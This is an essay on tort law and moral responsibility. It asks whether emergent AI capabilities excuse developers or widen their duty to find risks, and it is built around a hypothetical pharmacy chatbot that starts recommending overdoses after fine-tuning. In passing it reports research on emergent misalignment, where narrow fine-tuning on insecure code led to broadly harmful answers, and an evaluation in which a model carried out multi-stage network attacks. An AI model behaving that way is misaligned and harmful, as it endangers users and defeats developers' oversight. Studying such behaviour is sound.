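# Does the unpredictability of emergent AI capabilities excuse developers from identifying risks, or widen their duty to?

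## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions. Developers don't specify in advance everything the finished model will be able to do. They find out by testing it, and some of the results surprise them. Other surprises appear only after the public starts using the model. Researchers call many of these surprises *emergent*.

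People disagree about how a developer's responsibility changes when an unexpected capability leads to someone getting hurt. Some say the surprise excuses the developer, because nobody can fairly be blamed for missing a risk that no one could have predicted. Others say it widens the developer's duty, because models have surprised their makers so often that a careful developer now expects more surprises and has to look for them and prepare for them. A third group would set fault aside and use some other rule to decide who pays for the harm. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the words "emergent" and "foreseeable" in several senses.

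### What "emergent" means

An emergent capability is a model's ability that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller or earlier models. This definition goes back to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) found that researchers have since used the word both for sudden jumps in performance as models grow and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained for. Discussing responsibility requires two more senses: behaviour that appears after fine-tuning, and abilities that are discovered only when somebody looks for them.

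Three-digit addition is the standard example of a sharp gain with scale. In the results that Krakauer and colleagues cite, a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Extending the first two results on the usual logarithmic scale would have suggested about 30% for the largest model, though two points are weak evidence of a trend. In later studies, researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are.

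An ability can also be unplanned without appearing suddenly. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) that Anthropic had not trained Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. But in the blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a researcher suspects that Anthropic did train for those skills, explicitly and seriously. Outsiders can rarely settle such a disagreement, because usually only the developer holds the training records.

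Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and then got harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment, and they know of nobody who had predicted it. They defend the word "emergent" by pointing to model size, since the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and almost absent in the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning is a problem for developers largely regardless of size, because test results for the old version may no longer describe the new one.

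Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and extra training to find out what a model can do. When testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview network access and explicitly directed it to attack vulnerable networks, it carried out multi-stage attacks. A tester who had only chatted with it might have seen no sign of this ability. After release, a user can also reveal an ability by supplying a tool or instruction that the developer never tried. The model already had that ability when it was released, so the developer's failure was in testing rather than prediction.

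Krakauer and colleagues object to most of this usage. They argue that in the study of complex systems, emergence requires a new and simpler description of how a system behaves, and that an observer's surprise is not enough. That is a good objection in science, but the looser usage is somewhat useful in a dispute about blame, where the question is what an observer could have expected.

If "emergent" means "unpredictable by extrapolation", then by definition nobody could have predicted an emergent capability by extrapolating. That doesn't settle anything about a particular accident, because someone still has to show that the capability involved was emergent in this sense. Developers can also anticipate trouble without extrapolating from smaller models, for example by testing the finished model.

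### An invented case: the pharmacy assistant

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions for a chain of pharmacies. Customers complain that the answers are too long, so the developer fine-tunes the model to give shorter ones, intending no other change. It checks that the answers are now short and releases the update. But the model has also begun to recommend dangerous doses. The developer didn't test for this because nobody connected the length of an answer with the dose in it. A patient follows the advice and is poisoned by an overdose.

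The closest experiments give mixed evidence on how realistic this is. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three small models on short factual answers about engineering and biomedicine. On one test of instruction-following, the median reply shrank from 190 words to 20. Scores on four tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.4 points. A developer who re-ran only MMLU would have seen almost no change. But the fine-tuning was meant to teach new facts, and the researchers did not measure dangerous advice.

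The evidence on brevity conflicts. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, found that instructing models to be concise made 11 of 17 significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. But when Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned two models towards a cold, concise style, the models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Training for warmth raised the error rate on medical questions by 8.6 points. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, reply that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, with no change of tone, can do comparable harm. So the pharmacy case is plausible, but such a result is far from inevitable when a chatbot's answers are shortened.

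### The five elements of negligence

Suppose the patient sues. Her most likely claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to Cardi's *Purging Foreseeability* (2005), a negligence claim in most American states has five elements, and courts use some notion of foreseeability in deciding three of them.

| Element | What the patient has to establish | Do courts test foreseeability here? |
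| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | The developer owed reasonable care to people like her | Yes, in most states |
| Breach | The developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have | Yes |
| Factual cause | With proper care, the overdose would not have happened | No |
| Proximate cause | The poisoning is close enough to the risk that made the conduct careless | Yes |
| Injury | She suffered actual harm | No |

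Some lawyers count the elements of negligence differently. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, report that nearly every state uses four. The difference is mostly a matter of counting, since splitting causation into factual and proximate cause turns four elements into five.

Foreseeability here means *reasonable* foreseeability. A risk is foreseeable if a careful person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it, whether or not the defendant did. In *Figuring Foreseeability*, Owen (2009) traces this standard to an 1837 English case in which a man built a fire-prone hayrick at the edge of his land, and it burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court held him to the standard of ordinary prudence, rather than asking whether he had honestly followed his own best judgment. The pharmacy developer therefore gains little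 by proving that none of its staff thought of the danger, because it must also argue that a careful developer would not have thought of it.

Duty comes before the other elements, and a judge decides it. If the judge finds that the developer owed the patient no duty, her claim fails before a jury considers how careful anyone was. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, reports that most state courts still weigh foreseeability at this stage, though courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have stopped. Their approach matches the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law from the American Law Institute. Steenson (2023) explains that its drafters took foreseeability out of duty and made it a factor in breach. They also replaced the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability".

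Breach is normally a question for the jury, which compares the risk with the cost of avoiding it. Judge Learned Hand put the comparison into a formula in 1947: a person is careless who omits a precaution when

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the loss and $L$ its size. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, points out that the Restatement's drafters wrote foreseeability into two of these terms, so that what counts is the *foreseeable* likelihood and the *foreseeable* severity of harm. Some made-up figures show the effect. Say that running a set of dosing questions through the updated model would have cost $5,000, and that a serious poisoning costs $10 million. Leaving out the test was then careless if the foreseeable probability of such a poisoning, without the test, was above 1 in 2,000. Nobody will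 argue much about $B$ or $L$ here. The fight will be over $P$, and a developer who calls the failure emergent is in effect saying that the foreseeable $P$ was close to zero.

When deciding breach, the jury considers the whole range of injuries that the conduct risked. Cardi illustrates this with two friends who drink the same amount and pass out at the wheel while driving home. One knocks over a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent, even though they owe very different damages.

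Proximate cause concerns the injury that actually happened. It limits how remote a consequence a negligent person has to pay for. One Connecticut court, quoted by Abungu, wrote that the injury must be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". In the textbook example, which Zipursky repeats, a father hands his child a loaded gun and the child drops it on somebody's foot. Handing over the gun was careless and led to the injury, but it was careless because the gun might go off. An unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so the father is not liable.

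### Strict liability, and duties that come before any harm

Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how much care the defendant took. Under such a rule the patient would still have to show that the assistant's advice caused her poisoning, but the developer could not defend itself by proving that it had run every test a careful developer would run. She would not have to prove breach, so most of the argument about what anyone should have foreseen would be irrelevant.

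A duty to identify risks is an obligation to search for the ways a system could cause harm, before and after release. If a statute or contract imposed this duty, the pharmacy developer would break it on the day it released the update untested, even if every customer stayed well. Negligence and strict liability, by contrast, apply only after an injury. Cardi's drinkers would have been just as careless if they had both reached home without hitting anything, but nobody could have sued them for it.

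Still, negligence law contains something close to a duty to investigate. Zipursky notes that, according to a comment in the Restatement, reasonable care sometimes requires a person to gather information about how likely an injury is. A developer can therefore be at fault for not knowing what a modest inquiry would have revealed. Although this obligation is called a duty, it is part of reasonable care, so it belongs under breach. The element called duty concerns whether the developer owed the patient any care at all. People arguing about AI often confuse the two.

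### One event, three descriptions

Whether the poisoning was foreseeable depends heavily on how one describes it. Three descriptions fit the pharmacy case equally well:

- some harm
- bodily injury from bad advice
- overdose after a change of style

Almost any developer could foresee that an update to a medical chatbot might do some harm, but far fewer would have foreseen an overdose after a change of style. Abungu expects both sides in AI cases to exploit this difference, with injured people describing the risk in general terms and developers emphasizing the particular chain of events. Many lawyers distrust the concept of foreseeability, and Cardi mentions a torts professor who teaches that it might as well be called "strawberry shortcake". A large part of the reason is that courts have not settled on how specifically the risk should be described.

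In Hand's formula, $P$ can only stay the same or rise as the description of the harm widens, because every overdose after a change of style is also a bodily injury from bad advice, and every bodily injury is some harm. A jury may put the risk well below 1 in 2,000 if it thinks about style changes, but well above that if it thinks about bad medical advice of every kind.

The patient must also name an untaken precaution, a specific step that the developer should have taken and did not, and show that it would have spared her, so she cannot win just by choosing the widest description. "Some harm" identifies no specific step. "Overdose after a change of style" suggests the right one, checking the doses after the style update, but only to a developer who already suspects that the update could affect them. "Bodily injury from bad advice", which is between the two in breadth, would give a developer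 reason to re-test the model's medical advice after any update, even without knowing which update would corrupt it or how.

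## The view that emergence excuses

The case for excusing developers starts from the patient's need to name an untaken precaution. It has four steps:

1. A person is to blame for an injury only if they could have taken a precaution and didn't.
2. To take a precaution against a risk, a person must first have identified the risk.
3. Nobody, however careful, can identify some of a model's capabilities before they appear.
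4. So a developer who fails to identify one of those capabilities has done nothing wrong.

The second step is stronger than it may look. Customers can ask an unlimited number of questions and a tester can try only some of them, so the tester needs an idea of what might go wrong. The pharmacy developer could have asked about doses, drug interactions, refunds or opening hours, and nothing about the update pointed to doses in particular. The threat of paying damages can't make a developer take a precaution it doesn't know it needs. But it might make the developer search harder or release fewer updates, and opponents of the excuse begin their argument with that possibility.

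The third step is an empirical claim. The writers who rely on it mostly support it with imagined machines rather than measurements.

### The excuse in law

Karnow (1996) gives the fullest legal version of this view in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*. He imagines an air traffic control system called Alef, made up of many interacting programs. Aircraft manufacturers, pilots and control-tower staff wrote many of them, and Alef itself produced others. Alef handles new problems by analogy with old ones, and sometimes the analogy is wrong. It might treat a plane's sudden loss of height as a sign of fuel trouble when the plane had just missed another one. It might also start routing planes too near to obstacles, because collision alarms go off long before a collision is close. No one programmed either behaviour. Engineers could easily forbid each one once they knew about it,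 but they don't know in advance. Karnow thinks that enough prohibitions to make Alef safe would also make it useless.

In law, an intervening cause is an event that comes between a careless act and an injury, as when a contractor builds a weak foundation and an earthquake later shakes a brick loose onto a pedestrian. If a court finds the event unforeseeable enough, it calls it a *superseding* cause, and the contractor is not liable. Karnow argues that courts should treat Alef's bad judgment calls as superseding causes, like an unexpected storm. He writes that it makes sense to hold people liable if they could prevent the next injury, but here nobody could without banning such systems. He proposes a registry that would compensate victims without settling who was responsible.

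I think the weak point is in how he applies the foreseeability test.

Karnow says that liability requires foresight of the *type* of harm, but he then asks whether anyone could have foreseen Alef's *specific* judgment calls. A mid-air collision is surely the first type of harm that the designer of an air traffic control system would think of, even though how it happened is surprising.

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes a narrower ground for the excuse. A learning system changes in response to what it encounters after release, which even the most careful designer can't control or predict. A court could therefore view the system's experience as a superseding cause. Scherer raises this as a possibility, and worries that victims might then have nobody to claim against. The reasoning fits a robot that learns on the job better than it fits the pharmacy assistant.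 Developers usually fix a language model's parameters before release, so the developer could have tested the same model that gave the fatal advice.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) argues that foreseeability becomes an arbitrary cutoff for liability when people can't follow how an AI system reaches its decisions. If even the creator can't foresee the effects, he argues, a reasonable person can't either. He presents this as a failure of the law rather than a defence for developers. The inference holds only if no amount of care would have made the effects foreseeable. Creators often fail to foresee an effect because they didn't look for it, and courts have refused that excuse since the case of the burning hayrick. Developers can also find out what a model does without understanding how it works. Someone who put 200 dosing questions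 to the updated pharmacy assistant might well find the dangerous answers without learning what caused them.

Other writers accept that some harms are unforeseeable but don't conclude that victims should go uncompensated. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, uses "emergence" for unpredictably useful behaviour, and expects it to cause injuries that have a victim but no perpetrator. He predicts that courts may have to rely less on foreseeability and find another way to assign liability. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, argue that investors can't calculate their risks while nobody knows how courts will treat unforeseeable harm. They oppose extending strict liability to such harm, and would instead compensate victims from a fund financed at least partly by the AI industry. Their point about investors supports having a clear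 rule, but that rule could equally be that developers always pay.

Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, doubts that superseding cause will fully shield developers from liability. Courts increasingly use comparative fault, in which a jury assigns each careless party a percentage of the blame. Another party's mistake then reduces the developer's share without cancelling it, and in states with joint and several liability, a developer with even a small share may have to pay all the damages. Kowert also quotes Judge Richard Posner's remark that a zoo can't escape liability for a mauling by blaming the tiger, since the zoo had a duty to guard against such attacks.

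Kowert also describes how unforeseeability can help a defendant by making $P$ in Hand's formula so small that there is no breach. This is the better defence for the pharmacy developer, who can argue that a careful developer would have thought the danger too unlikely to test for, without having to present the model's own answer as an outside event like a storm.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known philosophical version of this view concerns moral blame as well as liability. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With ordinary products, the maker passes control to the user through the operating instructions. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the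 maker is.

Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing the executive to miss a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but can't predict what the elevator will do on a particular afternoon. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of its normal operation. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to take responsibility for cases like this, which he calls the responsibility gap. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow holds a similar view.

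The main reply is that a manufacturer can control a risk without controlling each outcome. The manufacturer decides whether to sell an elevator that experiments on its passengers, whether to set a maximum wait, and what to tell the buyer. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers. He calls that a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. But someone injured by a learning machine will usually be questioning the decision to sell it.

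Another of his examples depends much less on unpredictability. A program diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and its programmer has designed it to err toward false alarms rather than missed cancers. Matthias says nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if the program's limits were clear beforehand. That is plausible, but mainly because the programmer took care over which errors the program would make.

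### How much the excuse covers

People who say that emergence excuses developers may mean any of three things, and the pharmacy developer's prospects differ greatly between them.

| Version | When the developer has an excuse | In the pharmacy case | Nearest supporters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete excuse | Nobody could predict the specific behaviour | Excused, even with no test of doses | Karnow, Matthias |
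| Testing excuse | Reasonable testing would have missed the behaviour | Excused only if a careful developer's tests would have missed the bad doses | Rane |
| First-report excuse | Nobody had yet reported the phenomenon | Excused only if nobody had reported that such an update can corrupt medical advice | None outright; Calo and Karnow come close |

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane (2026) argues that responsibility should depend on the creator's diligence, because ordinary people can't foresee how AI systems will behave, while creators could foresee much more if they investigated but currently have little incentive to do so. But Rane also accepts that some harms aren't preventable, and would let creators rebut a presumption against them with evidence such as independent tests on a representative sample of real uses. That evidence would give a creator something close to the testing excuse.

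The first-report excuse resembles the old rule that holds an owner responsible for a dog's second bite. Calo asks whether the law could likewise hold a robot's owner responsible the second time it hurts someone. Karnow's point that constraints are easy to impose once people know of a problem helps explain the reasoning. He also notes that foreseeability changes with time, as with bars, which once weren't liable for drunk customers they watched drive away but now may be. The development risk defence in product law is similarly limited by time, because it protects a producer only if no one could have discovered the defect with the knowledge then available.

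It can be hard to say when the first report came. One of Karnow's real examples is a hard-drive controller that corrupted data under some new operating systems, a failure whose cause he says no reasonable person would have predicted. But a news item in his footnote dates the discovery of the flaw to 1994. A software patch had corrected it, and the latest version of IBM's OS/2 then disabled the patch. The flaw was therefore already known, though its return may have surprised everyone. Emergent misalignment raises the same difficulty. Betley and colleagues' result with insecure code is no warning about shorter pharmacy answers if it is read narrowly, but it is a fairly direct one if it is read as a finding that narrow fine-tuning can damage unrelated behaviour.

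### The choice to build something unpredictable

The simplest objection to this view is that the developer chose to build an unpredictable system. Scherer himself argues that the designers may not have intended a particular act, but they did intend the system to act in ways they couldn't foresee. They had good commercial reasons for this. He describes C-Path, a program that learned to predict the course of breast cancer from tissue samples. It found that the supportive tissue around a tumour was a better guide than the cancer cells, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. A company that profits from surprises like that one has a weak case for denying responsibility for the harmful ones. Abungu develops a fuller argument based on developers' design choices.

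The complete excuse fails against this objection because it applies whether or not the choice was careful. Karnow overstates the difficulty when he answers that the only alternative is a ban. He admits that constraints are a matter of degree, and a developer can restrict what a system does or test it for longer without abandoning it. The first-report excuse is only slightly better. It excuses the first accident of each kind however little the developer tested, so it gives developers little reason to look for new problems. It may also be too harsh once a problem has been reported, since developers may still have no practical way to detect it.

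The testing excuse does hold. Building something unpredictable isn't careless in itself, any more than driving is, and a developer who had good reason to release the system and tested it properly can answer the objection. But this excuse depends mostly on the developer's reasons and testing, and little on whether the capability was emergent. The pharmacy developer would still have to show that a careful developer wouldn't have spent $5,000 on dosing questions, or that those questions would have missed the fault.

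How often the fault occurs matters a great deal here. If each dosing answer is dangerous with probability $q$, independently of the others, then a test of $n$ questions misses the fault completely with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

Suppose the test has 200 questions. If one answer in 50 is dangerous, the test has about a 2% chance of missing the fault. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the chance is 98%, and the developer can fairly say that a reasonable test of that size would probably have found nothing. At that rate, a pharmacy chain that gives 100,000 dosing answers a month would still give about ten dangerous ones. The developer could have known beforehand that 200 good answers can't rule out so rare a fault, so even if it is excused for missing the fault in testing, it isn't excused for leaving the answers unchecked after release.

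## The view that emergence widens the duty

People who think emergence widens a developer's duty can accept most of what Karnow says about Alef, including that nobody could have named the fault in advance. Their argument relies on the record of past surprises:

1. Large models have repeatedly done things that their developers neither planned nor predicted.
2. Developers know this, so anyone who releases or changes a model can expect some unplanned behaviour without knowing what it will be.
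3. A careful person who expects trouble prepares for it, even without knowing what form it will take.
4. So a developer who prepares only for the failures it can name has taken too little care.

A developer can often take precautions against a risk without identifying it first, and this is where the view conflicts with the excuse. The pharmacy developer could have released the update in one shop for a week, or had a pharmacist read every answer that mentioned a dose, without suspecting that shorter answers would be more dangerous. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, compares this to how courts treat people. Someone with a history of erratic behaviour still has to take reasonable care, and Rane thinks the people in charge of an erratic model should too.

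Hand's formula helps to explain why ignoring a whole class of risks can be careless even if each one is too unlikely to bother with. Suppose the update could introduce any of 100 dangerous faults, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 million injury. The expected loss from each fault is $100, so a $5,000 test for any one of them isn't worth running. But the expected losses add up to $10,000, so a single $5,000 precaution that stopped all of them would be. Leaving it out is careless when

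$$B < L \sum_i p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the foreseeable probability of an injury from fault $i$, and the sum covers every fault that the precaution would stop. The developer doesn't need to name any of the faults to do this calculation, though it does need a rough idea of the total. The precaution also has to be broad. If it would stop only a third of the faults, it would save about $3,300, and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

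### Opacity and autonomy as choices

Abungu adds a reason for holding the surprise against the developer. He thinks developers made their systems unpredictable, through what he calls *abstraction choices*.

In computer science, to abstract a component is to describe it only by its inputs, outputs and the relationship between them, so that its users can ignore how it works inside. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024) illustrate this with a coffee machine in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, which Abungu builds on. The manufacturer is responsible for a bad grind if the machine grinds whole beans, but the customer is responsible if it takes ground coffee. By choosing one design over the other, the manufacturer also takes a position on who should answer for bad coffee.

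Abungu applies this to two features of AI systems, opacity and autonomy. The systems are opaque because developers use neural networks with billions of interacting parameters, which perform better than simpler models that people can read, such as decision trees. They are autonomous because developers give them a goal or a reward and let them find their own methods, when the developers could have specified more of the decisions themselves. In both cases, the developer gives up some understanding or control in return for performance. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let the developer then use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

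The pharmacy update involved a choice of this kind. The developer defined the task purely by length, which left out doses, though nobody had decided that doses didn't matter.

Abungu considers three objections. The first is that these systems are intrinsically unpredictable, because of emergent behaviour and the limits of what designers can know. He replies that building a deep network is a form of abstraction, extended to very complex problems, and that developers could make their systems much less opaque if they thought harder about what they were leaving out. The second is that AI companies invest heavily in interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Abungu calls this a reaction to a problem the companies created, and says they still put performance first. The third is that the whole industry builds systems this way. He answers that courts have often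 found an industry's normal practice careless.

The reply about industry practice is good law. The reply about intrinsic unpredictability is much weaker, because a developer who wants a capable chatbot has no transparent alternative. Nobody knows how to build a decision tree that can discuss drug interactions with a customer, for example. Abungu partly concedes the point when he writes that the risks of abstraction are inseparable from its benefits. His argument works better for autonomy, since a developer can often use the same model but require a person to approve its actions. Even then, the existence of an alternative doesn't prove that the developer chose badly.

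### What Abungu would change

Abungu's proposal covers only lawsuits against developers for personal injuries caused by AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision. The pharmacy assistant only answers questions, so the proposal probably doesn't cover it. In his main example, an agent that schedules operations for a hospital wrongly gives a critical heart patient a low priority, and the patient dies.

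He proposes that courts keep the existing law where it already favours injured people, replace detailed factual inquiries at the duty stage with broad categories, and continue to leave breach and proximate cause to juries. The practical effect depends on how a state's courts currently treat foreseeability when they decide duty.

| Current approach to duty | Example | Abungu's change |
| --- | --- | --- |
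| Courts in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable | Oregon | None |
| Courts presume a duty, but policy reasons can defeat it | Iowa, Nebraska | Accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security |
| Courts examine the particular facts | New York | Treat all personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable |

Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. In a state like New York, the hospital agent's developer could now argue that the error came from an emergent interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer would have anticipated. A judge who agreed could end the case before a jury heard it. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would ask only whether the death belonged to the broad category, so the family wouldn't have to trace it to a particular abstraction choice. Abungu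 reports that Kentucky's courts have already moved towards broader categories, mainly because judges had been dismissing too many claims.

The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating argue that taking foreseeability out of duty demands too much of people and is unlikely to produce extra precautions, since nobody can guard against an injury they can't foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still count at the later stages, and that compensating victims matters as well as preventing harm. He adds that developers might respond with general precautions, such as using more transparent models. He answers the possible concern that his rule would discourage useful innovation by arguing that it covers few cases and that a careful developer could still win on breach.

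That answer also shows that the reform is modest. Abungu says that breach and proximate cause already treat both sides fairly, but he lists an unexpected chain of events among the reasons a claim can fail at proximate cause. So the hospital agent's developer could lose its argument about emergence before the judge and then repeat it to the jury. The family would gain a trial, which is valuable, but they might still lose it.

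Abungu mostly argues for a wider duty. He says much less about how hard a developer must look for risks, which is a question of breach.

### Where other writers differ

Selbst and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from abstraction. They imagine a doctor who relies on software that misses a tumour because the image was unevenly lit. If the software accepts any image, its design implies that the doctor needn't worry about lighting. They want courts to question that division of responsibility before accepting it. A court might decide that AI errors in general are common enough to be foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted this one. It might also find neither the doctor nor the developer at fault. Abungu turns the same idea into a rule that favours injured people.

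*The Legal Construction of Black Boxes* (Kumar, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian, 2021), an earlier version of their work, helps answer Bathaee's worry about opacity. It explains that a court can examine where the developer drew the boundary without necessarily examining what happens inside the model. A jury could ask why the pharmacy developer checked only length without needing an expert to explain the network's parameters.

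Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks existing law needs less change. He argues that negligence requires only a foreseeable *category* of harm, and that writers who see a crisis have exaggerated how unpredictable AI is. Abungu, by contrast, accepts that the systems are unpredictable and asks who made them so. Herbosch relies on the claim that current AI is "weak", meaning limited to specific tasks whose dangers are easy to identify, such as a collision for a self-driving car. His later article, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), similarly compares today's agents to traditional products.

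Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the same kind of model can work as a programmer, a research assistant and a customer-service representative. "Limited to specific tasks" is therefore a poor description of today's leading models, and a developer who sells such a model for every purpose faces a very long list of possible harms. Herbosch's reasoning still works when the developer supplies the model for one job, such as assisting a pharmacy, where a wrong dose is an obvious risk.

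The law professor Gabriel Weil also wants courts to read foreseeability broadly, but at the proximate cause stage. According to Abungu, Weil thinks a developer should be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. But Weil doesn't think a broader reading is enough. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, he criticizes current law for requiring provable negligence at all.

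Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but would make breach easier to prove. If a model's behavior closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, he would let the victim reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The pharmacy patient could plausibly use this rule, since customers can legitimately expect a pharmacy's assistant not to recommend an overdose.

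Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because what they find can become evidence against them. A court can fault a developer for not looking, but someone still has to show what a proper search would have found to prove that the failure mattered. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability isn't enough, and that regulators or independent experts need the power to make sure developers investigate.

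### Blame for not knowing

The moral case for a wider duty has to answer Matthias, who holds that people are responsible only for what they control. Philosophers have a standard reply called *tracing*, which follows blame back to an earlier choice. For example, a driver may be too drunk to control the car when it hits someone, but we still blame the driver because drinking before driving was a choice.

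Holly Smith applied similar reasoning to ignorance in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know about the danger because he hasn't kept up with the medical journals that reported it. Smith calls his failure to read them a "benighting act" and the harmful treatment an "unwitting wrongful act". She requires the later act to fall within the risks that the person knowingly ran by staying ignorant. She treats it as a difficult question whether the doctor is to blame for the injury or only for failing to read.

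The pharmacy developer's benighting act would be releasing the update after checking only the length of the answers. The developer knew that it might be missing something, but it is unclear whether it knowingly risked an *overdose*.

In *The Truth about Tracing* (2009), John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini discuss how much a person has to foresee to be blamed for the results of an earlier choice. They are replying to Manuel Vargas, who imagined a teenager, Jeff, who decides to become a jerk because it seems to make other boys popular. Years later, as a manager, Jeff lays off some employees with casual cruelty, unaware that he is doing anything wrong. Vargas doubts that we can trace the blame back to Jeff's teenage decision, since no teenager could have foreseen those layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that Jeff could have foreseen treating some people badly because of the character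 he was choosing, and that this is enough.

By the same reasoning, the developer needn't have foreseen an overdose after a change of style, provided it could have foreseen that a poorly tested medical chatbot would give some people harmful advice. But making answers shorter isn't bad in itself, as Jeff's earlier choice was. Smith's doctor is at fault only because doctors ought to read their journals, and the developer is at fault only if it ought to have tested more than the length of the answers. Tracing therefore can't show by itself how much testing a developer ought to do.

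Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a legal method that resembles tracing. They want courts to look past an AI system's autonomy to the human choices that shaped it, and to treat the safety protections built into the system as evidence of how much care its developers took. This would at least give courts something specific to examine, and the pharmacy developer would have little evidence of care to offer.

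### The expert's standard of knowledge

Courts answered part of the question about testing in older cases about dangerous products. The plaintiff in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), Clarence Borel, had developed asbestosis and a related cancer after working with asbestos insulation for more than thirty years. He sued the manufacturers for failing to warn him. A federal appeals court, applying Texas law, said that manufacturers must have the "knowledge and skill of an expert". They must keep up with scientific research, and courts will presume that they know what it shows. They must also test their products, and do more testing when the products might be more dangerous.

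The manufacturers said that nobody had recognized the danger to insulation workers until the 1960s. But researchers had described asbestosis in other asbestos workers decades earlier, and the manufacturers had never tested how their products affected the people who installed them. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturers. The ruling is a strong precedent against a broad excuse for dangers that nobody has yet reported, because the earlier reports concerned the same substance in a different job.

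A developer held to this standard couldn't excuse itself by saying that none of its staff had read about emergent misalignment. It would have to consider whether a finding about insecure code might also apply to its own fine-tuning. Since a wrong dose can kill, it would have to test a medical assistant more thoroughly than one that recommends films.

*Borel* is an imperfect precedent for AI. It was a product liability case, and although Herbosch expects courts to treat AI agents as products, he acknowledges that the classification isn't straightforward. He thinks AI developers should generally meet a high professional standard, but notes that courts have hesitated to impose one on programmers. The bigger difference is that asbestos manufacturers could have read about a particular disease and looked for it in their customers' workers, while AI developers can often learn from research on emergence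 only that something unexpected may happen.

### From some surprise to this one

A developer may be able to foresee that a model will behave unexpectedly, but that doesn't show that the developer should have found the particular risk that led to someone's injury.

Suppose the developer has the budget to test for only 20 of the 100 possible faults and has no reason to think any one more likely or more harmful than another. If one of the faults is present, the developer has an 80% chance of missing it, even though it knew there might be a fault and searched as well as it could. A larger budget would improve the odds, but as Herbosch points out, the cost of further improvement eventually exceeds the benefit.

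The patient has two ways around this. The first is to name a general precaution that would have protected her whatever the fault was, such as having a pharmacist read every dose before the customer saw it. Then she doesn't need to prove that anyone should have discovered the fault. Her case depends on what the precaution would have cost and whether it would have worked.

Or she can argue that the developer did have a reason to test answers about doses before other things. This is a good argument in the pharmacy case, but it depends little on emergence. Even if no model had ever surprised anyone, a careful developer would test these answers because customers ask about doses and wrong answers can kill. The record of past surprises adds a reason to repeat the test after an update that seems unrelated to doses.

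The developer of a general-purpose model has much less to guide it. If it tested sensibly and took the general precautions that were worth taking, its testing still excuses it for a fault it missed, even though some surprise was foreseeable. A court that held the developer liable anyway would be making it pay for being surprised, which critics would call strict liability under another name.

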